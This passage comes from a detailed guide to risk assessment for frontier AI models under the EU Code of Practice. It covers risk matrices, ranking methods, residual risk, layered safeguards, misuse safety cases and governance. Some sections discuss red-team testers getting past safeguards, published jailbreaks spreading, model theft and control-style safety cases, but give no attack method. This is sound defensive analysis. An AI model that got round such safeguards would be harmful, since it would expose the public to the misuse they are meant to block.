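The researchers propose two better tests. One is to publish predictions before the results of a controlled trial are known, and the other is to compare the risk models with security companies' records. For example, one model predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks in which it both steals and locks files. The researchers expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice.

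Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. AI models and criminal methods change at the same time, so an increase in attacks might have a cause other than AI. The risk models also assume unrestricted access to AI and passive defenders, so if attacks did not increase, the experts might have overestimated AI, or safeguards and better defences might have worked. To distinguish these explanations, a developer would need to record the number of attacks, how many attackers had access to AI, and what defenders changed.

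### Harms without an attack

SaferAI's equation requires an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. Murray and colleagues believe that all four of the Code's mandatory risks have these features, but they have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. The method seems to fit biological attacks best, because they have clear steps and a recognisable harm, although the most important number, how many people would attempt one, is largely unknown. For loss of control, the AI model takes the place of the attacker and there is no ordinary baseline. A manipulation campaign has an organiser and steps, but no agreed unit of harm.

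The equation does not suit gradual harms, which SaferAI excludes from its method. When people slowly come to depend on a few AI models for news, for example, nobody is making an attempt that could succeed or fail. An analyst could instead multiply the number of people affected by the average effect on each, and track both over time. That calculation would still leave out how these effects build on one another. For example, if newspapers close because readers have left, the remaining readers have fewer alternatives to AI.

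## Ranking the risks: scores, risk matrices and their errors

By this stage, a developer may have a simulated range of losses for one risk, a rough probability for a second and only a few sentences about a third. To decide which to work on first, it needs to express all three in a comparable form. Measure 3.4 of the Code accepts several such forms.

| Format | Example | What a reader can tell from it |
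|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "Moderate" or "critical" | Which of two risks is worse, if the words differ |
| Qualitative matrix | Probability unlikely, impact high | Whether a risk is rare or mild as well |
| Quantitative matrix | 1–5% chance of losing €1–10 billion | Rough limits on the expected loss |
| Probability distribution | 10% chance of losing at least €1 million, 2% chance of at least €1 billion | How the chance falls as the loss grows |

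Samwald and colleagues also allow "semi-quantitative" estimates, a term Touzet and colleagues use for methods that attach numbers to verbal categories. Touzet and colleagues give the example of Britain's National Risk Register, in which the government compares threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

### Building a matrix and a register

A risk matrix needs numerical limits on both axes. The matrix below combines the money bands from the severity scale above with the register's likelihood bands, as given in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021). To rate a cell, the assessor adds its two band numbers. A total of 4 or less is low, 8 or more is high, and anything in between is medium.

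| Likelihood in a year | 1. Under €100m | 2. €100m–1bn | 3. €1–10bn | 4. €10–100bn | 5. €100bn or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. 25% or more | Medium (fraud) | Medium | High | High | High |
| 4. 5–25% | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 3. 1–5% | Low | Medium | Medium (hospitals) | Medium | High |
| 2. 0.2–1% | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 1. Under 0.2% | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium (pathogen) |

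The three risks in brackets are invented. A risk register records what their position in the matrix leaves out.

| Scenario | Estimate for the coming year | Range for the probability | Owner | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fraud | 60% chance of losing €50 million | 40–80% | Head of account security | Add checks on new accounts |
| Attack on hospitals | 2% chance of losing €2 billion | 1.5–2.5% | Head of cyber safeguards | Extend misuse monitoring |
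| Engineered pathogen | 0.02% chance of losing €100 billion | 0–0.1% | Head of biosecurity | Run an uplift trial |

The owner should be one person with the authority to carry out the next action, and the action should have a date. Measure 7.3 requires the developer to put its estimates and their justification in the Model Report, which is much easier if the register is up to date.

### Two companies' scoring schemes

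The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also releases AI models, scores each hazard from 1 to 64. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, give the formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency scores range from 1 ("very low probability") to 4 ("high probability"). Each of the other four factors scores 0.5, 1 or 2. For example, a permanent hazard scores 2 for duration and a transient one scores 0.5.

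The formula has no term for the number of people harmed or the money lost. Suppose a coding assistant often deletes a user's file. The hazard is frequent (4), permanent (2), instantaneous (2), easy to detect (0.5) and random (2), so it scores 4 × 4 × 2.5 = 40. A hazard with a very low probability can score at most 16, even if it would kill millions of people.

Detectability is also an odd thing to multiply by. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects to a similar factor in an older engineering method, because being able to detect a hazard doesn't make it less severe. Under NVIDIA's formula, a watermark that makes disinformation easy to detect could cut the score by more than a third, even if no one acts on the watermark. Early detection can reduce harm, but an assessor can include that effect in the severity estimate.

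The document's sample entry, for disinformation, scores 49 before safeguards and 5 after them. No combination of the permitted values gives 49 (the nearest possible scores are 48 and 64), so the entry can only illustrate the layout.

NVIDIA's preliminary rating is sounder because it involves no arithmetic. NVIDIA scores a model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and uses the highest of the three scores. This still assumes that a 4 for autonomy is as serious as a 4 for intended use. A frontier model gets a 5, which requires a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee. Simkin and colleagues write that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models at the time.

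The risk matrix in *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), from the South Korean internet company NAVER, has axes for impact and type of service but none for likelihood. Impact covers effects on people and on values such as physical safety. A service is "special" if it falls in an area that Korean law treats as high-impact, and otherwise broad or narrow in scope. A special service with a high impact needs an impact assessment before launch and further evaluation afterwards. For a narrow service with a low impact, the company sets basic safety measures and deals with problems after launch.

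This is a reasonable way to decide how much checking a new service needs, since nobody has good data on likelihood before launch. It can't rank risks, because a harm that happens daily and one that happens once a century may fall in the same cell. NAVER's 2024 framework called for new assessments of the most capable systems every three months and had a separate scale for loss of control, which the 2026 framework lacks.

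### Arithmetic on ranks

The numbers on most of these scales are ordinal, which means they show the order of the categories but not how far apart they are. Krisper explains that adding or multiplying such numbers has no defined meaning, because they are only labels for categories. If "very low" means a 0.1% chance and "high" means 50%, the true ratio is 500, but in NVIDIA's formula it is 4.

Anyone may therefore relabel the bands if they keep the same order, but doing so can change the ranking. The table shows the product of the band labels for each of the three invented risks.

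| Labels, from lowest band to highest | Hospitals | Fraud | Pathogen | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Hospitals |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (a lower product is worse) | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | Fraud and pathogen |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 16 × 1 = 16 | 1 × 16 = 16 | All equal |

In a 2013 study of the oil and gas industry, Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel found that the way a risk matrix ranks risks can depend on whether its scores rise or fall as risk increases. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises their work. Of the 30 papers they examined that presented risk matrices as good practice, 25 used scores that rise with risk and five used scores that fall. Oil IT's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example in which reversing the scale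 changed whether "severe losses" or preventing a blowout came first.

Adding band numbers is meaningful if every band on both axes is the same multiple of the one below, because the sum then roughly tracks the logarithm of the expected loss. The matrix above doesn't meet this condition, since its likelihood bands rise about fivefold and its severity bands tenfold. Moving a risk up one severity band and down one likelihood band therefore leaves its total unchanged but about doubles its expected loss.

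### Errors that better labels don't fix

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found mathematical faults in risk matrices that remain even when the bands have exact limits. The first is poor resolution, as a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. In the matrix above, two risks in the same inner cell can differ almost 50-fold in expected loss, since one may be nearly five times as likely as the other and cause nearly ten times the loss.

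Matrices can also put two risks in the wrong order. Consider these two:

- A 0.9% chance of losing €900 million has an expected loss of €8.1 million. It is in likelihood band 2 and severity band 2, so its rating is low.
- A 1.1% chance of losing €110 million has an expected loss of €1.2 million. It is in likelihood band 3 and severity band 2, so its rating is medium.

The second risk ranks higher although its expected loss is almost seven times smaller. Krisper repeats a similar case from Cox's work, based on an American military standard. Leaking one ounce of fuel five times an hour loses 52.5 pounds a week, but is rated lower than one 10-pound leak a week.

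Cox's minimum requirement for a risk matrix, "weak consistency", is that every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom one, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains. A high cell can therefore never share an edge with a low cell. If the 1.1% risk above were in a high cell and the 0.9% risk in the low cell next to it, the "high" risk would be the smaller of the two. The same problem would arise along any shared edge, so there must be a medium cell in between.

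The matrix above passes this test. No risk in a high cell has an expected loss below €250 million, and none in a low cell has one above €20 million. But the test allows errors between low and medium, like the one in the example, and between medium and high.

Weak consistency also rules out a high rating anywhere in the bottom row, because that row includes probabilities close to zero. A one-in-100-million chance of losing €100 billion has an expected loss of only €1,000. Yet many assessors would most want a high rating in the corner for rare catastrophes. They may have good reasons, but they are then ranking by severity and should say so.

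Risk matrices perform worst when likelier risks are also milder. A simpler matrix might divide probability at 50% and loss at €50 million, and rate a risk high if it is above both lines, medium if it is above one and low if it is above neither. If the percentage chance of each risk and its loss in millions always add up to 75, a 60% chance of losing €15 million is medium, with an expected loss of €9 million, while a 40% chance of losing €35 million is low, with an expected loss of €14 million. Every medium risk in this example has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so tossing a coin would give better rankings than the matrix. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. AI may well present many such cases, since small frauds are common and engineered epidemics have never happened.

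Ratings also depend on how finely the assessor divides the scenarios. A 5% chance of losing €500 million is a medium risk. If the assessor splits it into ten mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance of the same loss, each one is a low risk, although the total probability is still 5%. The Code leaves the level of detail to the developer, which could lower every rating by dividing scenarios more finely. To prevent this, a developer can decide how to group scenarios before making any estimates, then rate each group's total risk as well as the individual scenarios.

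Moving the band edges has a similar effect. With an edge at 0.8% instead of 1%, the 0.9% risk above would be medium too. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel varied the edges systematically and found that small changes could reorder the risks under most scoring systems. According to JPT, there are no well-established rules for where the edges should go.

### The case for using a matrix anyway

A team can place 100 scenarios on a matrix in an afternoon, whereas one of SaferAI's detailed risk models can take an expert a month. A matrix also gives engineers, lawyers and executives a single picture to discuss. Where nobody has evidence for a figure such as 0.02%, it may be more honest to say "very unlikely". Julian Talbot, a risk consultant, points out that Cox recommended caution and careful explanation, and did not tell people to give matrices up.

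The evidence that matrices help people understand risks is mixed. Sutherland and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix correctly answered an average of 7.6 of 18 questions comparing risks, and people who read a short text answered 7.2, a difference that chance could explain. In the second, the researchers changed the labels on the bands from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, to show that each band was five times the last. The average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4.

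The colours in a risk matrix also bias people's choices. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the experiments, found that people preferred actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this preference. Smith et al. (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, found signs in industry data that professional assessors push likelihoods towards the middle of the scale and consequences towards the top. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study in which matrices improved decisions.

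A numerical range can express ignorance as well as a word can, so the argument about invented numbers is weaker than it looks. An assessor who writes "0–0.1%" claims no more knowledge than one who writes "very unlikely", and the reader doesn't have to guess how unlikely the assessor means. A matrix is still useful for a first sort and for presenting results, provided the developer keeps the estimates behind it, does no arithmetic on the band numbers and looks again at any risk near the edge of a band.

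### Ranking without a matrix

A developer with numerical estimates can rank risks directly, but it has to choose what to rank them by. Each column below gives a different order.

| Risk | Chance of losing at least €10 million | Expected loss | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | **60%** | €30 million | €50 million |
| Hospitals | 2% | **€40 million** | €2 billion |
| Pathogen | 0.02% | €20 million | **€100 billion** |

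Expected loss works best for frequent harms, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

A loss exceedance curve, which is the same as Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, shows the chance of losing at least each amount. If one risk's curve is above another's at every amount, it is the larger risk by any sensible measure. Here the curves cross, so the developer has to decide which size of loss matters most. Fraud is the most likely to cause a loss of at least €10 million, hospital attacks are the most likely to cause one of at least €1 billion, and only the pathogen could cost €100 billion. Krisper recommends drawing the curve alongside a second one that shows how much risk the organisation is willing to take.

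The third approach is to rank by the worst plausible case. Britain's register partly follows this approach by estimating the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each threat. This draws attention to catastrophes, but the result depends on what counts as plausible. If the cut-off is one in 1,000 a year, the pathogen, at one in 5,000, is excluded. A developer should therefore set the cut-off before it sees the estimates, and publish the ranking by expected loss alongside the ranking by worst case.

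### Three questions with different answers

Deciding where to spend money requires knowing what each safeguard costs and achieves, which even a perfect ranking of risks by size would leave out. Cox showed that matrix categories can't be used to allocate resources effectively. Ziosi and colleagues describe one purpose of risk management as ranking efforts to reduce risk, which produces a different list from ranking the risks themselves. Ranking the tests that the developer could run next produces a third.

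| | Hospitals | Fraud | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | **€40 million** | €30 million | €20 million |
| Safeguard | More misuse monitoring | Checks on new accounts | Biology skills for vetted laboratories only |
| Yearly cost of safeguard | €4 million | €1 million | €30 million |
| Reduction in expected loss | €10 million | €15 million | €20 million |
| Reduction per euro spent | €2.50 | **€15** | €0.67 |
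| Most that a further test could be worth | Nothing | Nothing | **€14 million** |

Hospital attacks are the largest risk, but the fraud checks reduce risk the most per euro. The figures in that row can change once the developer has bought the first safeguard, because two safeguards may stop the same attackers. If one safeguard reduces several risks, its row should include all of them.

A test is worth paying for only if some possible result would change what the developer does. The expected loss from hospital attacks might be from €30 million to €50 million. The monitoring removes a quarter of that loss, so it saves at least €7.5 million and costs €4 million. The developer should therefore buy it whatever the test result. The fraud checks would save at least as much as they cost even if they were ten times less effective than expected.

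For the pathogen, testing whether the model gives real help could change the decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it does, with an expected loss of €100 million a year, and an 80% chance that it gives none and adds no risk, which averages to the €20 million. Without further evidence, the developer would leave the model open, because that costs €20 million on average and restricting it costs €30 million. With a perfect test, the developer would restrict the model only if it gives real help, at an average cost of €6 million (20% of €30 million). The test is therefore worth up to €14 million.

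Real tests are sometimes wrong. If this one detected real help 80% of the time and gave a false alarm 10% of the time, it would be worth about €9 million, or nothing if the developer had already decided to release the model without restrictions.

The calculation weighs a rare loss of €100 billion only by its expected value. A developer that is more cautious about catastrophes could reasonably restrict the model first and lift the restriction if the test found no problem. A poor return on a safeguard also does not make a risk acceptable, because acceptability is a separate decision under the Code.

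### When the ranges overlap

Many risk estimates are too uncertain to give a clear ranking. Suppose the 90% range for one risk's expected loss is €10–100 million and the range for another is €5–500 million. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the second risk is larger in only about 62% of simulations. But its mean is more than three times as high (€133 million against €40 million) because it has a small chance of being very large.

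A developer could treat two risks as tied unless one is larger in, say, 80% of simulations, and report a range of ranks such as "second to fourth". It should then break the tie by asking which risk has the cheaper safeguard or the more useful test. Spending weeks on the exact order of two tied risks is a waste if the developer will deal with both anyway.

The order of two risks can be clear even when their ranges overlap. For example, the damage from two kinds of cyberattack might depend on how many criminals can obtain the model. If that number is uncertain, both ranges will be wide, but one attack may do twice the damage of the other in every simulation. The developer can find this out only by comparing the two risks within each simulation, because the final ranges don't show it.

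### Severe risks that nobody can estimate

The risks with the least evidence are the easiest to rank wrongly. OpenAI, for example, says that it estimates probability and severity for the Code's mandatory risks other than manipulation. A risk without an estimate cannot be placed on a matrix, and a spreadsheet that treats the blank as zero will rank it last. An assessor makes a similar mistake by scoring a risk "low" for lack of evidence of harm when nobody has looked for any.

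The Code, by contrast, invokes the precautionary principle in its recitals, particularly for risks where the scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment, and Measure 4.1 requires the safety margin to account for uncertainty in the assessment. One way to apply this is to rank such a risk by the upper end of its range until better evidence arrives. The pathogen's expected loss would then be €100 million instead of €20 million, which would move it from last place to first.

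Moving a risk up the list because its range is wide makes much more sense for deciding what to research than for deciding which safeguards to fund. A severe, poorly understood risk with a plausible pathway to harm should be near the top of the list of things to investigate, with an owner and a deadline. If the investigation narrows the range and the upper end falls, the risk can move down. If safeguards were always funded in the same order, the vaguest fears would take money from harms that are already happening, and nobody would have much reason to study those fears.

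## Residual risk and the decision to proceed

A developer uses the ranking to decide which risks to work on first, but whether it may release the model depends on the residual risk. To estimate this, the developer first assesses the risk from the model at its full capabilities, without safeguards. It then tests each safeguard, estimates how much misuse would still get through, and recalculates the risk. Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to compare the risk before and after safeguards.

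### Recalculating the risk

In the invented ransomware example, expected harm is $20 million a year without AI and $72 million with a model that has no safeguards, so the added risk is $52 million. The table shows what remains if safeguards deny the model to a given share of the groups that would misuse it.

| Share of misusers denied | Added risk that remains | Total with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
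| None | $52 million | $72 million |
| 40% | $31.2 million | $51.2 million |
| 80% | $10.4 million | $30.4 million |
| All | Nothing | $20 million |

These figures assume that the added risk falls in proportion to the share of groups denied, which is true if the groups that get through are typical. If 80% are denied, 60 of the 300 groups attack with the model's help and cause $14.4 million of harm. Of the 200 groups that were active before the model existed, 160 carry on without it and cause $16 million. The other 80 denied groups would have attacked only with the model's help, so they do nothing. The total is $30.4 million.

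The groups that get past safeguards are probably more skilled and patient than the rest. If that fifth of the groups accounts for half of the added harm, the remaining added risk is $26 million instead of $10.4 million. The $10.4 million could also be too high, because a group that gets through only after weeks of effort gains less than one with free access. Some of the blocked groups may switch to another company's model, which would leave the victims no better off even though the attacks no longer stem from the first developer's model.

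Safeguards on a hosted model stop working if someone steals the model. If there is a 10% chance that the model is stolen at the start of the year, giving every group full access, the expected added risk rises from $10.4 million to about $14.6 million. Commitment 6 of the Code therefore requires developers to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include outside groups without state backing, which Samwald and colleagues define as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A developer that publishes its model for download can't filter requests on other people's computers or recall the copies, so it can't count on either when estimating residual risk.

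### Safeguards with a shared weakness

Most developers use several safeguards at once. Suppose that training the model to refuse harmful requests stops 80% of misusers, and a separate filter also stops 80%. Multiplying the two shares that get through (20% × 20%) gives 4%, which would leave only $2.1 million of added risk.

That calculation is correct only if people who get past one safeguard are no more or less likely than others to get past the other. If both safeguards miss the same requests, everyone who gets past the first also gets past the second, so 20% get through and the remaining added risk is $10.4 million, five times the first answer. If half of those who get past the first also get past the second, 10% get through and the remaining added risk is $5.2 million.

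Two safeguards trained on the same examples are likely to share weaknesses, since both may fail on requests unlike those examples. A developer can measure the overlap by testing the second safeguard on requests that got past the first. It should also test all the safeguards together, because a real misuser would face them together.

Different users' successes aren't independent either. If one person finds a general way past the safeguards and publishes it, many others can use it until the developer fixes the fault. Safeguards that block 90% of misusers for 46 weeks of the year, but only 10% for the other six, block about 81% on average. Halving the repair time would raise the average to about 85% without making the safeguards stronger.

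Appendix 3.3 of the Code covers these points in general terms. Developers must test their safeguards under attack and consider whether they work as planned, whether anyone has got round them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The more a developer relies on a safeguard to make the risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard.

### From a safeguard test to a risk estimate

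A developer that relies on safeguards has to explain how its test results support its conclusion about risk. It can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds that apply to misuse. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. Once tests show that the model is capable enough, the developer needs a "control" case, in which it argues that safeguards keep the risk low.

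*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for a hypothetical developer. The case aims to show that an AI assistant with safeguards does not raise expected harm above a fixed limit. It covers harm caused by "novices", who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

The developer first measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. Testers then try to get useful answers from the protected assistant. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). This gives a curve for each tester showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time.

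Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because constant bans would leave the testers little time to look for other weaknesses. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer lets them continue but adds a time penalty. The size of the penalty is based on the results of a second group of testers, who try to get past the identity checks on new accounts.

The next step, the "uplift model", uses the time novices spend getting past safeguards to estimate risk. It also requires estimates of how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time and how long novices are willing to keep trying. Getting past safeguards leaves a novice less time for the attack, so good safeguards lower the chance of success before the novice gives up.

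In the invented example below, 100 novices a year attempt an attack. Ninety give up after three months and the other ten after a year.

| Situation | Chance of success within three months | Chance of success within a year | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.019 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.02% | 0.4% | 0.058 |

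The assistant adds 0.171 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.039 with them. If the limit is 0.05 a year, the developer can release the version with safeguards. This method does not assume that people who get past the safeguards are typical, which matters because the ten most persistent novices account for 77% of the remaining added risk.

After release, testers keep looking for weaknesses, including in newly published methods, and the developer updates its estimate of the residual risk. If the estimate approaches the limit, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate reaches it.

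### Where the safety case is weakest

The estimate of how long novices will keep trying has the least evidence behind it. No safeguard test can measure it, so the developer has to survey experts. If 20 novices instead of ten were willing to try for a year, the added risk in the example would be 0.069, well above the limit, even though the safeguards performed the same.

The argument also covers only novices and one pathway to harm. The first claim in Clymer and colleagues' outline is that the assistant poses no risk of the relevant kind in any other way. This is a very strong claim for a capable model, because experienced criminals might also use it. A developer would need separate evidence about them, and would have to add up the risk from every pathway before comparing the total with the limit.

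The safety case also assumes that the developer can reduce a rising risk within a month, a period that Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary. If the safeguards failed completely and the added risk built up evenly over the year, one month of failure would bring the year's total to 0.05, which is the limit, and two months would bring it to 0.061. The developer may know from experience how long a repair takes, but its willingness to restrict a popular product for weeks is harder to establish in advance.

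Finally, the conclusion rests on many separate claims. The outline has 11 that no further claim supports, including that the testers are better than real novices and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a developer were 95% sure of each and the claims were independent, it would be only 57% sure that all 11 were true. To be 95% sure of them all, it would need to be about 99.5% sure of each. Murray and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty with quantified safety cases, and add that simple ways of combining claims often assume independence without good reason. Several of the claims are deliberately cautious, so the risk could still be below the limit if one of them were false. The 57% is therefore not the probability that the risk is below the limit.

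Clymer and colleagues' approach is still better than reporting a safeguard's success rate alone, because a critic who disputes the conclusion can point to the claim that fails. The developer can then say what evidence would settle the dispute.

### Applying acceptance criteria

The Code doesn't set a limit like the 0.05 above, so each developer has to justify its own acceptance criteria in its Framework. If a developer uses risk tiers, it must define them by what the model can do, although it may also use the model's tendencies or estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The Framework also has to outline the safeguards that each tier would require.

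Samwald and colleagues list three sources of error that the safety margin has to cover:

- **The risk may change.** The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example because it gains new tools.
- **The assessment may be wrong.** Tests may have failed to bring out the model's full abilities. The developer should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
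- **The safeguards may fail.** People may get round them or switch them off.

Suppose the developer in the ransomware example has decided to accept up to $25 million of added risk a year. Its estimate of $10.4 million is below that limit, but it assumes that safeguards deny the model to 80% of misusers. If they deny it to only 60%, the added risk is $20.8 million. If the safeguards still stop 80% but new tools raise the added risk without safeguards from $52 million to $65 million, $13 million remains. Either error alone keeps the risk within the limit, but both together raise it to $26 million. A developer that checked one possible error at a time would wrongly conclude that its margin was large enough.

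The overall risk needs its own safety margin. If one filter protects against both cyberattacks and biological attacks, a fault in it would raise both risks. The developer should therefore calculate the overall risk both for a normal year and for the case where a shared safeguard fails.

Measure 4.2 requires a developer to hold a model back, add safeguards and reassess if the risk is unacceptable or will foreseeably become so soon. The duty covers developing and using the model as well as selling it, so a developer can't avoid the duty by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

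A developer that writes its own criteria can write lenient ones. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that developers choose what counts as "safe", which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism only partly applies to companies that have signed the Code, because they must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed and keep a record of key decisions that the AI Office can request. However, the public may see only a summary, and companies don't have to describe their choices in a way that makes them easy to compare.

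### Thresholds for capability and for risk

A capability threshold is defined by what the model can do, such as reliably solving task D, and a risk threshold by the harm the model adds, such as no more than $25 million a year.

Murray and colleagues observe that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which are only a source of risk. A model is much more dangerous if anyone can use it than if only 50 vetted companies can, even though its capabilities are the same. Murray and colleagues want estimates that a company or regulator can compare directly with a limit on the risk itself, and they cite 2024 work by Koessler and others on the subject.

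The case for capability thresholds is mainly practical. A developer can test in a few days whether a model solves task D, and an outsider can repeat the test. Risk estimates are much less certain. With moderate errors in each factor, the $72 million estimate had a 90% range from $18 million to $288 million, so the true figure could have been above or below a limit of $50 million. A developer under commercial pressure could also bring the estimate under the limit by adjusting a number that nobody can check, such as how many criminals would attack.

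A developer can use a risk limit to set its capability tiers, then use the tiers to make decisions. The table shows this for the $25 million limit, with invented figures for models weaker and stronger than the one in the ransomware example.

| Hardest task reliably solved | Added risk without safeguards | Added risk if safeguards deny 80% of misusers | Smallest share that safeguards must deny |
|---|---|---|---|
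| Task B | $30 million | $6 million | 17% |
| Task C (the ransomware example) | $52 million | $10.4 million | 52% |
| Task D | $110 million | $22 million | 77% |
| Task E | $200 million | $40 million | 88% |

Safeguards that deny the model to 80% of misusers are just sufficient at task D and insufficient at task E. To allow for a safety margin, the developer should put a tier at task D and require stronger safeguards there. The developer then makes the difficult estimate in advance, when it has less reason to want a particular answer. But if the estimate is wrong, the tier will be in the wrong place, and the developer may keep it at task D long after the number of attackers has changed.

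The Code takes a similar middle course. Tiers must refer to capabilities, but Measure 4.1 also requires the developer to justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable. To do that, the developer needs some argument about how the capabilities lead to harm, not just a list of them.

### Forecasting the next tier

Strong safeguards take time to build, so a developer must start on them before a model reaches a tier. For each risk with tiers, the developer must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Samwald and colleagues allow the estimate to be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and to draw on surveys and forecasts that several companies have produced together. The developer must state its assumptions and, after release, make its best efforts to collect information that would improve the estimate.

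A single date is of limited use for planning. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance of reaching the next tier by March and a 50% chance by September. The necessary safeguards take six months to build. If the developer aims to have them ready for September, it accepts a 50% chance that a model will reach the tier before then. To reduce that chance to 10%, it has to have the safeguards ready by March, which means starting work six months earlier. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, so even that may be too late.

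The forecast also makes the developer's judgement easier to check. If the developer's models reach three tiers in a row earlier than it thought likely, the AI Office has good reason to ask for a wider safety margin.

### When a rival has already released a comparable model

Some companies' safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which may let a company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a comparable model without adequate safeguards. The argument for these clauses is that holding back achieves little once the same capability is available elsewhere.

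Suppose a rival's model has already raised the yearly harm from ransomware to $72 million. Most criminals who want help now have it, so a second model without safeguards might add only another $6 million. Compared with a world with no AI models, however, either model alone could add $52 million. If the rival repaired its safeguards or withdrew its model, criminals could move to the second one and most of the harm would continue.

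Each company that uses its clause can also give others more reason to use theirs. Once the second company has relaxed its safeguards, a third can point to both to justify relaxing its own. If ten companies each add $6 million, the total is $60 million, although each could truthfully describe its own contribution as small. Repairing one company's safeguards would then achieve very little, because criminals would have nine other models to choose from.

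The AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories at the July 2026 taskforce meeting. CADE reports that the Office wants companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. According to the German publication Digital Magazin, the Office's account of the meeting appeared on 3 August and set strict conditions on evidence and procedure. The magazine adds that a company would have to document which rival model it uses as a reference and which checks it still carries out, and that there is no final method for showing that the rival's model is less safe. CADE's summary contains none of these details, so they may be the magazine's own interpretation.

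Such a clause seems hard to reconcile with the text of the Code. Measure 4.2 allows a developer to proceed only if the risks from its model are acceptable, and makes no exception for competition. The relief for a "similarly safe or safer model" wouldn't normally help either, because the developer must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, which it rarely does for a competitor's closed model. A rival's release still changes what attackers can do and how much a given safeguard achieves. The developer can account for these changes in its risk estimate and then apply the same acceptance criteria.

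### Who owns the decision and who checks it

The people who want to release a model should not be the only ones to judge whether it is safe. Commitment 8 of the Code divides the work into four responsibilities. The table shows the arrangement that the Code presumes sufficient for larger companies, provided it is appropriate to the risks.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
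| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Conducting risk assessments and supporting and monitoring risk management | An executive who runs neither, such as a chief risk officer |
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body |
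| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether the process is adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with internal audit and outside help as appropriate |

The head of research is an owner of the risk, probably because someone who can delay the model or change its training should also answer for the consequences. That person also gains from an early release, but the separate executive provides an assessment that the owner didn't write. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as one board member in place of a committee.

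Commitment 8 doesn't specify who makes the final decision to release a model. A company could satisfy the table above and still let the head of products overrule the chief risk officer. It would be safer to require both to agree and to send any disagreement to the board committee with written reasons. The Model Report must describe how the company made the decision, including whether outside evaluators or governments influenced it, so the AI Office should be able to see which arrangement the company used.

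The European Commission's October 2026 report on this part of the Code treats the allocation of responsibilities as the point most in need of clarification. It interprets the text based on its wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives developers a detailed checklist. It covers two other requirements in less depth. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, because a chief risk officer who can't get computing time for a test can provide little oversight. Developers must also have a healthy risk culture, and one sign the Code suggests is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

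### What reopens the decision

A decision to proceed depends on assumptions that may stop being true. Measure 7.2 therefore requires the developer to list, before release, the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for proceeding would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the developer must carry out a new full assessment.

The list is most useful when each condition comes with a number. In the ransomware example, with a limit of $25 million, the developer could commit itself to reopening the decision in these cases:

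| Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Tests suggest that safeguards deny the model to fewer than 60% of misusers | The limit requires at least 52%, which leaves little margin |
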